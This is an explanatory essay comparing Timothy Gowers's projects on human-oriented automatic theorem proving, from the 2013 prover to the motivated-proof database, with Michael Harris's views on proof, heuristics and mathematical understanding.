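# Michael Harris on Timothy Gowers's program for human-style automated theorem proving

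## What did Gowers want a computer to do, and how did his first prover work?

Timothy Gowers and Michael Harris are research mathematicians who disagree about the role of computers in mathematics. Since about 2010, Gowers has worked on programs that find proofs the way people do, and he has long thought it very likely that machines will take over most of the work of finding proofs. Harris holds that mathematics is a human practice. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, published in Silicon Reckoner, he calls the technology industry's vision of "a mathematics without mathematicians" logically absurd, and he counts Gowers's forecast as a version of that vision.

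Gowers won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1998 for research connecting functional analysis with combinatorics. He holds the chair of combinatorics at the Collège de France and a research professorship at Cambridge. He also edited *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics* and writes a widely read blog. He has long been interested in how people come to think of proofs. In 2009, he set up Tricki, a Wikipedia-style collection of problem-solving methods, with Olof Sisask and Alex Frolkin. Around the same time, he ran the first Polymath project, in which volunteers worked together on a research problem in the comments of his blog.

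Harris is a number theorist at Columbia. In 2001 he and Richard Taylor proved a major case of the local Langlands conjecture, part of a large program that connects number theory to the study of symmetry. His book *Mathematics without Apologies* (2015) portrays the profession, and since 2021 he has written the newsletter *Silicon Reckoner* about the mechanization of mathematics.

### Finding proofs and checking them

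Gowers wanted to build an automatic theorem prover, a program that takes a mathematical statement and finds a proof of it without human help. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks whether each step is valid in a proof that somebody has written in a formal language. Rewriting an ordinary argument in such a language is called formalization, and it can be very slow. In an essay for Boston Review, Harris recounts that Tom Hales launched a project in 2003 to formalize his own proof about the densest way to stack spheres, and that Hales and his team needed eleven years to finish. Harris adds that checking proofs differs from generating them, though the people who foresee superhuman mathematics want to combine the two.

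In *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, a lecture for Microsoft, Gowers distinguishes two approaches. The human-oriented approach imitates as closely as possible the way a person would find a proof, while the machine-oriented approach exploits a computer's far greater speed and memory. The human-oriented approach is older. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built their Logic Theory Machine of 1956 out of rules of thumb they had noticed themselves using. Then, in the 1960s, J. A. Robinson introduced resolution, a single rule of inference that a computer can apply repeatedly (roughly, from "P or Q" and "not P or R", conclude "Q or R"). Resolution proofs were often close to unreadable, but the method was so much more effective than earlier ones that most researchers dropped the human-oriented work. Woody Bledsoe, at the University of Texas, was the main exception in the 1970s,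 but when funding fell, many of his students had to move to more commercial fields. The machine-oriented approach had a major success in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP took eight days to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for six decades.

Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, think brute force probably won't be enough, at least for most of mathematics, though they concede that theorem proving might turn out like chess, where it beat the grandmaster's eye for patterns. Any hard problem leads to further problems, which lead to more, and a program that searches generously at every level soon faces more possibilities than any computer can examine. People somehow avoid this. A huge search may be the only way to find a proof like that of the Robbins conjecture, which is a string of rather arbitrary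 steps with nothing along the way to signal progress. But most proofs that mathematicians find have a story behind them, in which somebody identifies the main difficulty and finds a way round it. They argue that a program will need human methods to find proofs of that kind.

They also argue that watching people closely yields techniques one would otherwise miss, and they support this with a small example. A group is a set with a multiplication, an identity element e, and an inverse b⁻¹ for each element b. Suppose that a subset S of a group contains xy⁻¹ whenever it contains x and y. The task is to show that S contains the inverse of each of its elements. A program that Raymond Reiter designed in the 1970s starts with an element b of S and looks for x and y in S with xy⁻¹ = b⁻¹. It tries x = b and y = b, which would require bb⁻¹ = b⁻¹, finds that this equation is false in a small sample group,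 and backs up to try again. A person is more likely to notice that b is the only element available and substitute it for both x and y. This gives bb⁻¹ = e, so e belongs to S, and taking x = e and y = b then gives b⁻¹. From this they conclude that if a fact looks essential and one can apply it in only one way, one may as well apply it, even without seeing how it will help.

Ganesalingam and Gowers also had a practical motive. Mathematicians had mostly ignored automatic provers, and the two thought a prover that wrote like a human mathematician might win them over. So they took an extreme human-oriented position in the field and refused on principle to let their program make large searches or heavy calculations. According to the abstract of Gowers's later Isaac Newton Institute talk, *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*, after the recent advances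 in AI he would defend the human-oriented approach "more tentatively".

### How the program worked

Mohan Ganesalingam had excelled in mathematics as a Cambridge undergraduate, then took a master's degree in Anglo-Saxon and a doctorate on the language of mathematics. He and Gowers spent three years planning the program, largely on a private blog that grew to more than a million words. They wrote the program itself in about ten days in January 2013 and spent another ten on the part that turns its proofs into English.

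The program keeps a list of hypotheses, which are statements it may assume, and a list of targets, which are statements it still has to prove. Each move changes the lists in a logically sound way, and the problem is solved when no targets remain. There are 27 types of move in a fixed order of preference. The program makes the first move it can in that order, then starts again from the top.

Deletions come first on the list. They remove targets that the program has already proved and hypotheses it no longer needs. Tidying moves come next and put the problem in a more convenient form. For instance, if the target is "every x with property P has property Q", the program adds "x has property P" to the hypotheses and keeps "x has property Q" as the target. The main moves follow, and they apply a hypothesis, a definition, or a fact from a small built-in library. Among these, reasoning forwards,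 from what is known to its consequences, ranks above reasoning backwards, from the target to something that would be enough to prove it. A move the designers call suspension ranks lower still. When the program has to prove that some object exists and has no candidate, it gives the object a name, carries on as if it had chosen one, and makes the choice later. Substituting equals for equals comes last.

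The order puts safe moves before dangerous ones, where a move is safe if it is likely to belong to the eventual proof. Splitting "P and Q" into two statements can do no harm. Expanding a definition is riskier, because the program can't reverse this step and may miss a shorter argument that uses the original term. Ganesalingam and Gowers had theoretical reasons like these for some of their choices, but they admit that they made others simply because those seemed to work. Some features serve only to imitate human thinking. For example, the program deletes hypotheses it has finished using because people stop thinking about such facts, although this makes no difference to its performance.

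The program never backtracks, meaning it never undoes a move to try another. Mathematicians do backtrack on hard problems, but the program's designers could not say how the searching people do differs from the kind no person would do. They postponed the question by limiting themselves to "routine" problems, which they define as those a good mathematician will typically solve easily without backtracking. One advantage is that when a problem is too hard for the program, it makes a few sensible moves and stops, whereas a prover with more freedom might produce pages of rubbish.

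One of their own examples shows how the moves work. The problem is to prove that if A and B are open subsets of a metric space, then so is A ∩ B, the set of points that lie in both. A metric space is a set in which any two points x and y have a distance d(x, y). A subset A is open if for every x in A there is a number δ > 0 such that every point y with d(x, y) < δ is also in A. On the number line, the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set. The set is no longer open if we add the endpoint 1, because there are points outside it as close to 1 as we like.

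1. The hypotheses are "A is open" and "B is open", and the target is "A ∩ B is open". No reasoning move applies, so the program unpacks the target. It takes a point x of A ∩ B as a new hypothesis, and must now find a δ > 0 such that every y with d(x, y) < δ lies in A ∩ B.
2. It splits the new hypothesis into "x is in A" and "x is in B".
3. Since A is open and x is in A, there is a number η > 0 such that every point within distance η of x lies in A. The program adds this and deletes the two hypotheses that produced it.
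4. It does the same for B and gets a number θ > 0. (A person would write "similarly", but the program has no means of spotting the symmetry.)
5. Forward reasoning has now run out, so the program suspends δ. It assumes that d(x, y) < δ, with δ still unchosen, and the target becomes "y is in A ∩ B". It also records that δ must not depend on y.
6. It splits this target into "y is in A" and "y is in B".
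7. Working backwards, it replaces "y is in A" by d(x, y) < η, which would be enough, and "y is in B" by d(x, y) < θ.
8. The library contains the fact that if a < b and b ≤ c then a < c. Since d(x, y) < δ, it will do to have δ ≤ η and δ ≤ θ, and these become the targets.
9. Finding a positive number no bigger than either of two given ones is a standard problem with a stored answer, the smaller of the two. So δ = min{η, θ}, and the proof is complete.

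Turning the program's moves into prose was surprisingly simple. Each type of move has a template, a sentence with gaps for the particular facts, and the program fills in the templates in the order of the moves. The result is correct but repetitive, because it states each fact and then restates it as the reason for the next one. A further pass compares neighbouring sentences and removes the repetition. For example, "since A is open and x ∈ A" becomes "therefore, since A is open" if the text has just established that x is in A. The designers made the program always produce the same text for the same proof, so that they could not run it several times and show only the best attempt. They also required the text to report the program's actual steps, because a prover could find a proof through a search unlike human reasoning and then hide this behind readable prose.

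### The experiment on Gowers's blog

To test whether the program's prose would pass as human, they asked an undergraduate and a doctoral student to prove five problems it had already solved, without telling them why. In March 2013 Gowers posted all fifteen write-ups and invited readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style. He held back the replies until the end so that readers would not influence one another. Nobody suspected that a computer had written a third of the proofs, but this is fairly weak evidence that the prose could pass as human, because readers had no reason to suspect it. They found plenty to criticize in the program's proofs and preferred the human ones for most of the problems.

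Gowers set a harder test in a second post. This time he revealed that a program had produced one of the three write-ups of each proof, and he asked readers to say which. They could name one as definitely the computer's, name one as a guess, or answer that they had no idea. After a day or two the post reached the front page of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, which brought many more votes. The percentages below are calculated from the totals Gowers noted shortly before that, and they include the people who had no idea.

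| Problem | Votes before the link | Picked the program | Final votes | Picked the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A ∩ B is open) | 305 | 56% | 1,260 | 50% |
| 2 | 176 | 57% | 476 | 57% |
| 3 | 152 | 32% | 377 | 43% |
| 4 | 140 | 45% | 322 | 50% |
| 5 | 149 | 62% | 368 | 61% |

On the whole, readers picked out the program's write-up more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, but not reliably. On the third problem, early voters mistook the undergraduate's write-up for the program's more often than they identified the program correctly, by 55 votes to 49. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In the final count on the first problem, 266 of the people who were certain were right and 206 were wrong.

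The program also ended every proof with "we are done", and many voters noticed that exactly one write-up of each problem ended that way. This made the program easier to identify for a reason that has little to do with mathematics. On the other hand, the votes don't show how many of the people who were fooled were used to reading proofs. Ganesalingam and Gowers claim only that the output is not obviously a computer's, and the figures support that claim. They are not evidence for or against the larger hope that human methods will take a prover further than search, because older programs could already solve all of these problems.

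### What the program could not do

Its designers acknowledged that it covered little. It had no moves for proof by contradiction. It could not solve problems that require constructing a sequence, or even easy problems about compactness, a property defined by the families of open sets that cover a given set. It also handled equations too poorly to solve many routine algebra problems. Its order of preference failed on some other routine problems. When asked to show that the overlap of two subgroups is a subgroup, for example, it could draw useless conclusions about inverses when it needed to deal with products. Users had to enter problems in a rigid formal notation, and some small technicality would usually stop the program on a new problem.

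The designers expected to fix several of these faults quickly. Three years later, though, the journal version of the work, *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2016), still described a program for elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces. Any prover of this kind would need controlled backtracking for harder problems, and that remained to be worked out when Gowers announced a new project on his blog, Gowers's Weblog, in April 2022.

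## What did Gowers propose in 2022, and what became of it?

On 28 April 2022 Gowers published a 54-page manifesto for a new attempt at human-oriented theorem proving. The Astera Institute, a private science funder, had given him a grant lasting about three years, after which he would assess progress. He planned to hire up to three doctoral students and two postdocs, and he expected a core team of six to ten, including people already in Cambridge.

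In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, the blog post that summarized the manifesto, Gowers began with the puzzle that mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs even though there is probably no practical algorithm for finding proofs in general. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can take an arbitrary mathematical statement and either produce a proof or report that there is none. If one existed, we could use it to decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can do. Limiting the search to proofs up to a certain length doesn't help much. A computer could in principle try every possible proof up to that length, but this would take far too long, and there is no practical shortcut if P ≠ NP (the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find).

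Gowers's broad answer was that these theorems concern arbitrary statements, while mathematicians work on only a tiny fraction of statements and find proofs with much more structure than the formal definition of a proof requires. This answer is incomplete without an account of that structure, and Gowers made that the project's central question: what features of these proofs make it possible to find them in a reasonable time? He also wanted to know how people find proofs with so little backtracking. In his view, having a program search through "silly" options that no person would consider avoided the problem.

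### Why he chose rules over training

Gowers planned to use good old-fashioned AI, in which people work out how they do a task and then write that down as explicit rules. He granted that it had fallen out of favour partly for good reasons. It is very hard to write rules for distinguishing pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, but a neural network can learn to do it from examples. Still, he thought machine learning was weak in areas that matter for mathematics, such as reasoning, common sense, and learning from only a few examples. After readers commented on the post, he added a note that researchers had already made progress he hadn't known about on some of these weaknesses.

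Other reasons for the choice did not depend on what machine learning could do that spring. According to the project's *About* page, nobody could yet tell what mixture of rules and training would suit theorem proving best, and since several teams were already working on training, one more would add less than a team that tried something else. The two might also combine well, with rules cutting the possible next steps to a short list and a trained system choosing from it. *Human oriented automatic theorem proving*, a project page at CCIMI, a Cambridge institute for the mathematics of information, says the group would start with problems that other provers could already solve because it is easier to study how to avoid large searches when the problems are simple.

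Gowers's main test of success was whether programs could find a growing range of proofs "without cheating", meaning without built-in tricks for particular problems. As in 2013, he also discouraged searches that a human mathematician wouldn't need. He hoped to see programs useful at the level of a first-year undergraduate within a few years, and thought that even a prover limited to fairly easy problems could be a valuable teaching tool if it could explain how it found its proofs. In *Minutes*, his notes of the group's meetings, Gowers (2022) named a more specific target, the theorem that a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. He judged this "ambitious but not unrealistic". When Mateja Jamnik, a Cambridge computer scientist, pressed the group in May for clear criteria, Gowers conceded that the group had yet to work out what would count as success on the theoretical side.

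### Azerbayev's objection

Zhangir Azerbayev, a machine-learning researcher who counted Gowers among his mathematical heroes, responded on the day of the announcement with *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (Azerbayev, 2022). He divided the program into three goals. The first two were to learn what distinguishes the statements and proofs that interest mathematicians from the rest, and why people can find those proofs. The third was to use the answers to build a rule-based prover as good as a human. Azerbayev expected work on the first two goals to be very fruitful but thought the third had an "exceedingly low probability of success".

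Azerbayev's main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers write rules for a task, find a case that the rules don't cover, and add another rule, which exposes further cases. This had happened in vision, speech, language and board games, and machine learning had done better in each. He suggested that such tasks need "illegible" algorithms, which are too complicated for a person to discover and write down but that a computer can find through training. Playing Go well seems to need one, and he expected finding proofs to be more complicated than Go. He compared Gowers's program to linguistics, which has greatly improved our understanding of language but has not, he argued, helped anyone build machines that process it.

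Azerbayev also argued that if the human method could be written down, mathematicians would surely have discovered much of it by now, because telling students the method would be the best way to teach them. But books such as George Pólya's *How to Solve It* did not lead to ever more detailed descriptions, and students still learn by doing exercises. This argument is less convincing, because Azerbayev also says that hardly anyone has studied how mathematicians find proofs. Perhaps teachers haven't described the method because few have seriously tried.

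The group partly accepted the argument from history, which is harder to answer. Its *About* page concedes that important parts of finding proofs may rely on pattern recognition, which rules handle badly. But nobody knew where those parts began, and the group thought that rules might get further than they had so far. Even a prover that sometimes needed its user to choose between a few options would count as a success, since one could then train a machine to make the choices.

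### The algorithm of September 2022

Gowers (2022) described the group's starting point in *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm*. Like the 2013 prover, the algorithm makes one move after another until nothing is left to prove. Each move is one of nine basic types.

The worked example is a proof that if A and B are closed subsets of a metric space, their union A ∪ B is also closed. A set is closed if every point outside it is the centre of some ball that misses the set. So the algorithm takes a point x outside A ∪ B and looks for a δ > 0 such that the ball of radius δ around x misses both sets. Since x is outside both A and B, some ball of radius α around x misses A, and some ball of radius β around x misses B. The algorithm then proceeds as the 2013 prover did with open sets, leaving δ as a placeholder, which Gowers now calls a "metavariable", and finally setting it to the smaller of α and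 β.

Gowers also kept the older program's basic scheme, a list of move types in order of priority. He wanted to add principles that also take account of the problem at hand. The example shows why they are needed, since "closed" has at least three usable definitions, each of which leads to a sensible proof, and a ranking of move types doesn't determine which one to unfold.

The group also had to decide what knowledge to give a prover and in what form. The mean value theorem, a standard result of calculus, is used to prove that a function with a positive derivative is increasing. Gowers had noticed that undergraduates who have learned the theorem often don't see that it applies here. He suggested storing it as the statement that if the derivative of f always lies in an interval I, then f(b) − f(a) is b − a times a number in I. In that form, a program or a student can immediately recognize that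 the theorem fits the problem.

### Motivated proofs

One of the nine moves fills in an unknown object, but only with something already present in the problem. Logic doesn't require this restriction, since a proof can introduce a complicated object without explanation, check that it works, and still be correct. Gowers calls these objects rabbits out of hats. A motivated proof avoids them and is presented so that the reader can see where the ideas come from. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Bayer, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which Gowers co-wrote, credits the idea of a motivated proof to Pólya in 1949.

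Motivating every step of a proof is surprisingly hard, even for a first-year theorem. In May 2022 Matei Mandache, a member of the group, tried to motivate a proof of the intermediate value theorem, which implies that a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another must be zero somewhere in between. The easiest approach was to halve the interval repeatedly, each time keeping a half in which the sign changes. But he could not fully explain why anyone would then think of considering the limit of the left-hand endpoints.

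In 2022 Gowers also hoped to define precisely what it means to justify a proof in this sense, but he had no definition that satisfied him. In a 2025 post, *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, he described the group's practical substitute, a planned website where people would build proofs without being able to type any mathematics. They would instead select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject "obvious" suggestions. Someone who needed an object with a certain property would have to generate it through a series of moves, which would serve as a record of where the idea came from.

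Gowers's rule of thumb was that a theorem is an obvious thing to use if it is among ChatGPT's first suggestions in response to a fair prompt. When he told it that he had a function f from the real numbers to the real numbers and wanted to prove that f(z) = 1 for some z, its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem. The rule could fail with a more capable ChatGPT, which may immediately suggest things that would never occur to a person. Gowers foresaw that a suggestion might sometimes be far from obvious and still work, and he planned to pay moderators to check the entries.

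The database was meant for training AI. Published proofs leave out the failed guesses and what mathematicians learned from them, and Gowers thought that language models trained on such proofs had learned to "guess and check", which means guessing an object, testing it, and guessing again. When a problem is too hard, they produce an object without explaining where it came from, along with a faulty argument that it works. He expected these methods to reach a plateau, with models doing well on questions that a suitable expert finds fairly straightforward but poorly on research problems. Training on motivated proofs might take them further.

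Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund chose the database as one of 29 projects to support. Gowers aimed for around 1,000 entries within two years and hoped to have the website's interface ready by the end of 2025. In the abstract of a talk on 31 March 2026, Gowers (2026) reported a working prototype, built mainly by his group member Anand Tadipatri. He said it was still "very preliminary" and lacked many features it would need.

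### What Gowers thinks of the program now

The plateau didn't come. Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was in Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics close to his own work, and he hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

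Gowers still defended the human-oriented approach in his 2025 lecture at the Isaac Newton Institute. By 26 July 2026 he had given up one of his main reasons for it, the hope that his work would extend the range of problems a computer can solve. "That ship has sailed now, and that saddens me," he wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a post about a statement on AI and mathematics. He still saw value in his group's work, but it had become "a tougher sell".

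Gowers returned to the subject on 17 September in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers 2026). He expected some readers to think him pro-AI because he runs a theorem-proving group, but replied that the group was more of a reason to be anti-AI, because language models could now prove interesting theorems without any of its insights. The group had therefore had to "swallow the bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that exploit computing power keep beating systems built on researchers' own understanding. Gowers had always known that this might happen, but its speed surprised him. He still thinks it very interesting and valuable to understand how people find proofs, even if we can use language models as black boxes.

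So Azerbayev was right about the prover. But his first two questions remain open, because a machine can find proofs without explaining what makes them findable. It also isn't clear how much of Gowers's original argument has failed. He had claimed that a program can't find deep proofs by large searches, and that the way to avoid such searches was to learn how people avoid them. The second claim looks wrong, since nobody wrote rules telling the language models how a mathematician narrows a search. The first may still be right. In the August post Gowers suspected that the models succeed partly because they know so much and can make a great many failed attempts, and that the explosion of possibilities he had warned about might not have become apparent yet. Experts often gave a similar account of the new solutions, saying that they were amazed at first but then saw that the approach was not all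 that novel and that the right small hint might have led a person to it.

He thought that if people kept an advantage over computers for a while, it would be on problems where the possibilities branch so heavily that even a computer has to discard most of them early. He didn't expect the advantage to last, and warned that his remarks might soon be of interest only as a record of early August 2026. He said he would be convinced it had gone if a computer produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem in combinatorics, which used a method utterly different from anything he had thought of trying.

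## Where do Harris and Gowers agree about proof, and where do they part?

Harris was writing about machine proof before Gowers had presented a prover, but he has aimed most of his criticism at other people. When he discussed Gowers by name in Silicon Reckoner in the summer of 2026, he wrote about Gowers's forecast for the profession and whether an AI can be an author, and didn't mention the 2013 program or the 2022 manifesto. In October 2022 both men took part in a Toronto symposium on new technology and the future of mathematics, and Harris collected participants' impressions in *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*. In them, Maia Fraser, a mathematician at Ottawa, praised Gowers for an open and revealing tour of how one solves problems by computer. The two insights Harris himself picked out came from other speakers, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame and the philosopher Jeremy Avigad.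 We therefore have to compare what each man has written about proof to see what Harris's view implies for Gowers's program.

### The ghost's sentence

Harris's essay *Do Androids Prove Theorems in Their Sleep?* came out in the collection *Circles Disturbed* in 2012, the year before the Ganesalingam–Gowers program. It concerns a dream of the mathematician Robert Thomason that Harris had already discussed in a 2007 interview with Arkady Plotnitsky. Thomason reported that in the dream his friend Tom Trobaugh, who had recently died, spoke one sentence about perfect complexes, a kind of algebraic object. Thomason was sure the idea was wrong, but his search for the mistake led him to the main results of a paper in K-theory, and he named Trobaugh as his co-author.

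For Harris, Trobaugh's sentence is "nothing but a key idea". In *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, slides for a course at Columbia University, he reproduces passages from the essay and contrasts the sentence with the usual method of automatic theorem proving, in which he can find no key idea. A program starts from some axioms and the negation of the statement to be proved, then applies valid transformations until it reaches a contradiction. Harris calls this a sophisticated version of monkeys typing at random until they produce a masterpiece, except that programmers provide some guidance. He also compares it to a robot vacuum cleaner, which repeats simple moves until it has very probably covered the floor.

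The historian Stephanie Dick, whose 2015 dissertation Harris quotes in the slides, summarizes his argument that every step of a proof is the same to a computer, while a mathematician looks for the step that explains why the theorem is true. A proof therefore has a "topographical reading", in which some steps stand out, as well as a linear one, in which each line follows from earlier lines. Harris thinks that automatic theorem proving presupposes that "nothing really happens when a theorem is proved". He cites grammar as evidence, since logical formulas need almost no verbs but mathematicians use them constantly, and the ghost's eighteen words include "shows" and "extends". He concludes that a logical argument counts as mathematics only if it can form part of a narrative, and he suspects that nobody will ever make an android understand this.

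A year later Ganesalingam and Gowers made a very similar complaint when they contrasted the Robbins proof with proofs that have a story behind them. But they took the complaint as a reason to build a different kind of program. The method that Harris mocks is essentially resolution, which they had also rejected, so his image of monkeys describes their prover poorly.

Harris's complaint that all steps are alike still partly applies to the program. In its proof that A ∩ B is open, the nearest thing to a key idea is to let δ be the smaller of η and θ. But the program's ranking of moves doesn't mark this choice as more important to the proof than splitting "P and Q" in two. However, a proof this routine may not have much of a key idea for people either.

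Thomason's dream is a harder case for Gowers, since the ghost's sentence seems to come from nowhere. But a motivated proof needn't report how anyone thought of a step, only how someone could have. One could leave out the dream and look for considerations that would have made the idea worth trying. The case depends on whether such considerations exist, which Harris doesn't claim to know. He admits that he can't say what distinguishes Trobaugh's intuition from the principles behind a search. Harris's contrast would lose much of its force if Gowers could explain how such ideas arise, but if nobody can, a prover made of explicit rules will fail at the steps that matter most.

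### Reasons, and what people should understand

Harris explicitly agrees with Gowers on one point. In *Knowledge Collapse*, his June 2026 essay for Boston Review, he asks why mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers are, in a certain sense, distributed as randomly as possible. Harris answers that if they had some pattern instead, mathematicians would want to know why. He credits Gowers with the "no-coincidence principle", which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Harris adds that if there is no coincidence, there is a reason for that too. He suggests that such reasons are "the tokens of mathematical understanding". They may be proofs, diagrams or new definitions, but people must be free to share them.

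Gowers put a version of the principle to a different use in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), where he calls it the "no-miracle" principle. Mathematicians often say that an unproved statement is probably true, which is puzzling, because its truth is not a matter of chance. Gowers argues that they are judging how likely it is that there is a reason for the statement to be true. He regards these estimates as essential to any efficient search for proofs. Someone who wants to show that P implies Q will often look for a statement R such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates, and the mathematician has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it.

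Comparing their texts shows that both men also want more from a proof than a valid string of symbols. Harris quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin, who said that a good proof "makes us wiser", and remarks that proof checkers don't do this on their own. In the abstract of *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (2026), Gowers complains that mathematical writing is full of definitions and lemmas that seem to come out of nowhere and whose usefulness becomes clear only much later. He considers this a problem for people learning to do research as well as for AI.

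They don't always mean the same kind of understanding, though. The philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished "cartesian" proofs, which a person can take in as a whole, from "leibnizian" ones, which a person can check step by step. In Toronto, Harris singled out Ochigame's observation that the cartesian standard has become less strict as mathematics has grown more complex, while the leibnizian standard has become stricter. Harris teaches the cartesian kind with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks an uneducated boy for a square with twice the area of a given one. After the boy guesses wrongly, Socrates draws the square on the diagonal. It contains four triangles, each half the size of the original square, so the boy can see that its area is double.

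The picture makes it obvious why the result is true, but Socrates gives no hint of why anyone would think of the diagonal, so the proof is unmotivated by Gowers's standard. A long argument can also leave the reader with no view of the whole even though every step is a natural thing to try. Motivation is therefore distinct from both of Hacking's virtues, and a machine that produced motivated proofs might still not provide the understanding that Harris most wants.

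### Ten versions of Wiles's proof

Harris gave a fuller account of proof on 28 January 2021, in the lecture *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, where he argued against formalists. He quoted Avigad, who had written that an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal derivation. Harris granted that this view is "not completely hopeless", since it turns proofs into objects that mathematicians can study like any others. But he objected that mathematicians also care whether a valid proof is good. They ask if it is beautiful, if it helps them understand, and if it opens up new work. Harris knows that these judgements are open to criticism, and beside them he wrote "Elitist!", "Self-absorbed!" and "Self-perpetuating!" Still, he thinks that mathematicians need help with these judgements, and that philosophers concentrate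 instead on validity, which is almost always routine.

He proposes instead that "the goal of mathematics is to convert rigorous proofs to heuristics", meaning rules of thumb and ways of thinking that help people find things. Mathematicians use these heuristics to produce new rigorous proofs, then extract further heuristics from those proofs.

Harris's example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If ten experts each wrote out the proof as a sequence of logical deductions, they would produce ten different versions, each leaving out some details. Yet all ten would call their version Wiles's proof, and Harris says they would all be right. He infers that the proof is the starting point of an open-ended dialogue rather than "a self-contained artifact".

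The example is awkward for the view that a proof is just a formal derivation, because ten derivations would then be ten proofs. A formalist could reply that the versions share a plan, and that each is correct because some formal derivation corresponds to it. This explains why each version is correct, but the shared plan is what makes them all Wiles's proof, and plans aren't part of the formal definition of a proof.

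In his slides, Harris raises a difficulty for his own account. If a proof exists partly in conversation among a few specialists, it may be lost when they are gone. Wiles relied on an earlier result, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, and took it on faith because the experts had checked it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and a leading advocate of formalization, understands every other step of Wiles's argument. He has asked whether anyone could reconstruct the proof of that theorem from the published papers without the experts.

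### Does the objection reach Gowers?

Gowers isn't the kind of formalist Harris attacks, since the central question of Gowers's manifesto was what structure mathematicians' proofs have beyond what the formal definition requires. In *Replies to my fan mail*, a post from early 2022, Harris writes that formalizing bores him but that he has no objection to people who find it enlightening or fun. He objects to the doctrine that mathematicians are wrong not to adopt formalization and will eventually have to.

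However, Harris's account of heuristics exposes a gap in the 2013 program. Ganesalingam and Gowers built in heuristics from human practice, which the program used to produce proofs. But it had no way to turn those proofs into new heuristics, so it used the same list of moves on every problem, however many it had already solved. If Harris is right about the goal of mathematics, a program like this carries out only half of the cycle, from heuristics to proofs, and arguably the less important half.

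The prover also had no way to invent a concept. It could unfold the definition of an open set, but only after somebody had given it that definition. Harris's post quotes the number theorist Peter Scholze, who says he cares most about definitions. After thinking about one concept for a long time, Scholze needed another two or three years to write down the right definition. Harris calls this a creative act, and says that a definition then goes through a social process before others accept it.

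Harris's account of proof reads more like a justification of Gowers's wider work than an objection to it. Gowers's Tricki website was a collection of heuristics. When he restated the mean value theorem so that a student or a program would recognize where to use it, he turned it into a heuristic in very much Harris's sense. His database of motivated proofs would do this on a larger scale.

The remaining difference is the dialogue about a proof. Gowers's provers stop when no targets remain, whereas Harris's ten experts go on to teach the proof, rework it and argue about its other uses. It isn't obvious that only people can take part in this dialogue. A language model that learns methods from published proofs and uses them to prove something new seems to be converting proofs into heuristics, even if nobody can read those heuristics from the model.

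In his 2026 essay, Harris replies by drawing on First Proof, ten research problems that a group of mathematicians posed to test AI. Andrew Blumberg, one of the group, told him that mathematicians tend to assume a colleague's proof is in good faith, because colleagues have reputations to protect. Machines have no such constraint and can produce wrong proofs endlessly. Harris concludes that mathematical understanding requires a shared culture. But Blumberg's point is mainly about trust. Readers need some reason to think a proof is worth their time, and a proof assistant can provide one by checking a machine's proof. Once people understand the proof, they can discuss it, teach it and build on it like any other.

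### Can a machine prove well without taste?

Harris helped organize the Toronto symposium, and Gowers was one of the speakers. The meeting honoured Akshay Venkatesh, a 2018 Fields medalist, and took its theme from an essay of his. Woit (2022), in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, describes the essay's thought experiment. A program called Alephzero teaches itself school and college mathematics, works through all the exercises in a series of graduate textbooks, and then becomes available to every mathematician. Venkatesh asks what happens over the next decade.

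In his talk *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, Gowers argued against the division of labour that some people expect, in which computers prove things and humans, who have an aesthetic sense, tell them what to prove. He claimed that being good at proving statements is so closely tied to knowing which are worth proving that a program without this knowledge "will be extremely limited in what it can prove". He also argued, as Venkatesh had, that how interesting a statement is depends partly on objective features of how it fits into the rest of mathematics. If so, a computer could learn to judge which statements are interesting.

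His 2023 paper helps show why the first claim is plausible. A prover looking for a statement R between P and Q could consider an enormous number of candidates, nearly all of them useless, and it won't make progress unless it can pick out the promising ones. But a useful intermediate statement needn't be interesting in itself, and many lemmas are dull. A program might become very good at choosing statements that help prove a given theorem without being able to tell which theorems are worth proving.

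The results from language models since then fit this weaker version of the claim. The Next Web quotes Gowers as saying in August 2026 that they can find proofs of difficult statements as well as counterexamples. If proving well requires a sense of what is promising, they must have some of it. OpenAI's system had just solved ten open problems, but people had already thought those questions worth asking, so these successes don't show that a machine can choose good questions itself.

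The second claim conflicts more directly with Harris's view, stated in his 2022 post, that mathematics, as a human activity, is "irreducibly contingent". He gives K-theory as an example. He can't find a better description of its subject than the objects that mathematicians may legitimately call K, and he wonders whether the name helped to shape the field. If it did, how well a new result fits into K-theory depends partly on a historical accident. Gowers could accept all this, because a machine can learn which English sentences are grammatical even though English grammar is full of historical accidents.

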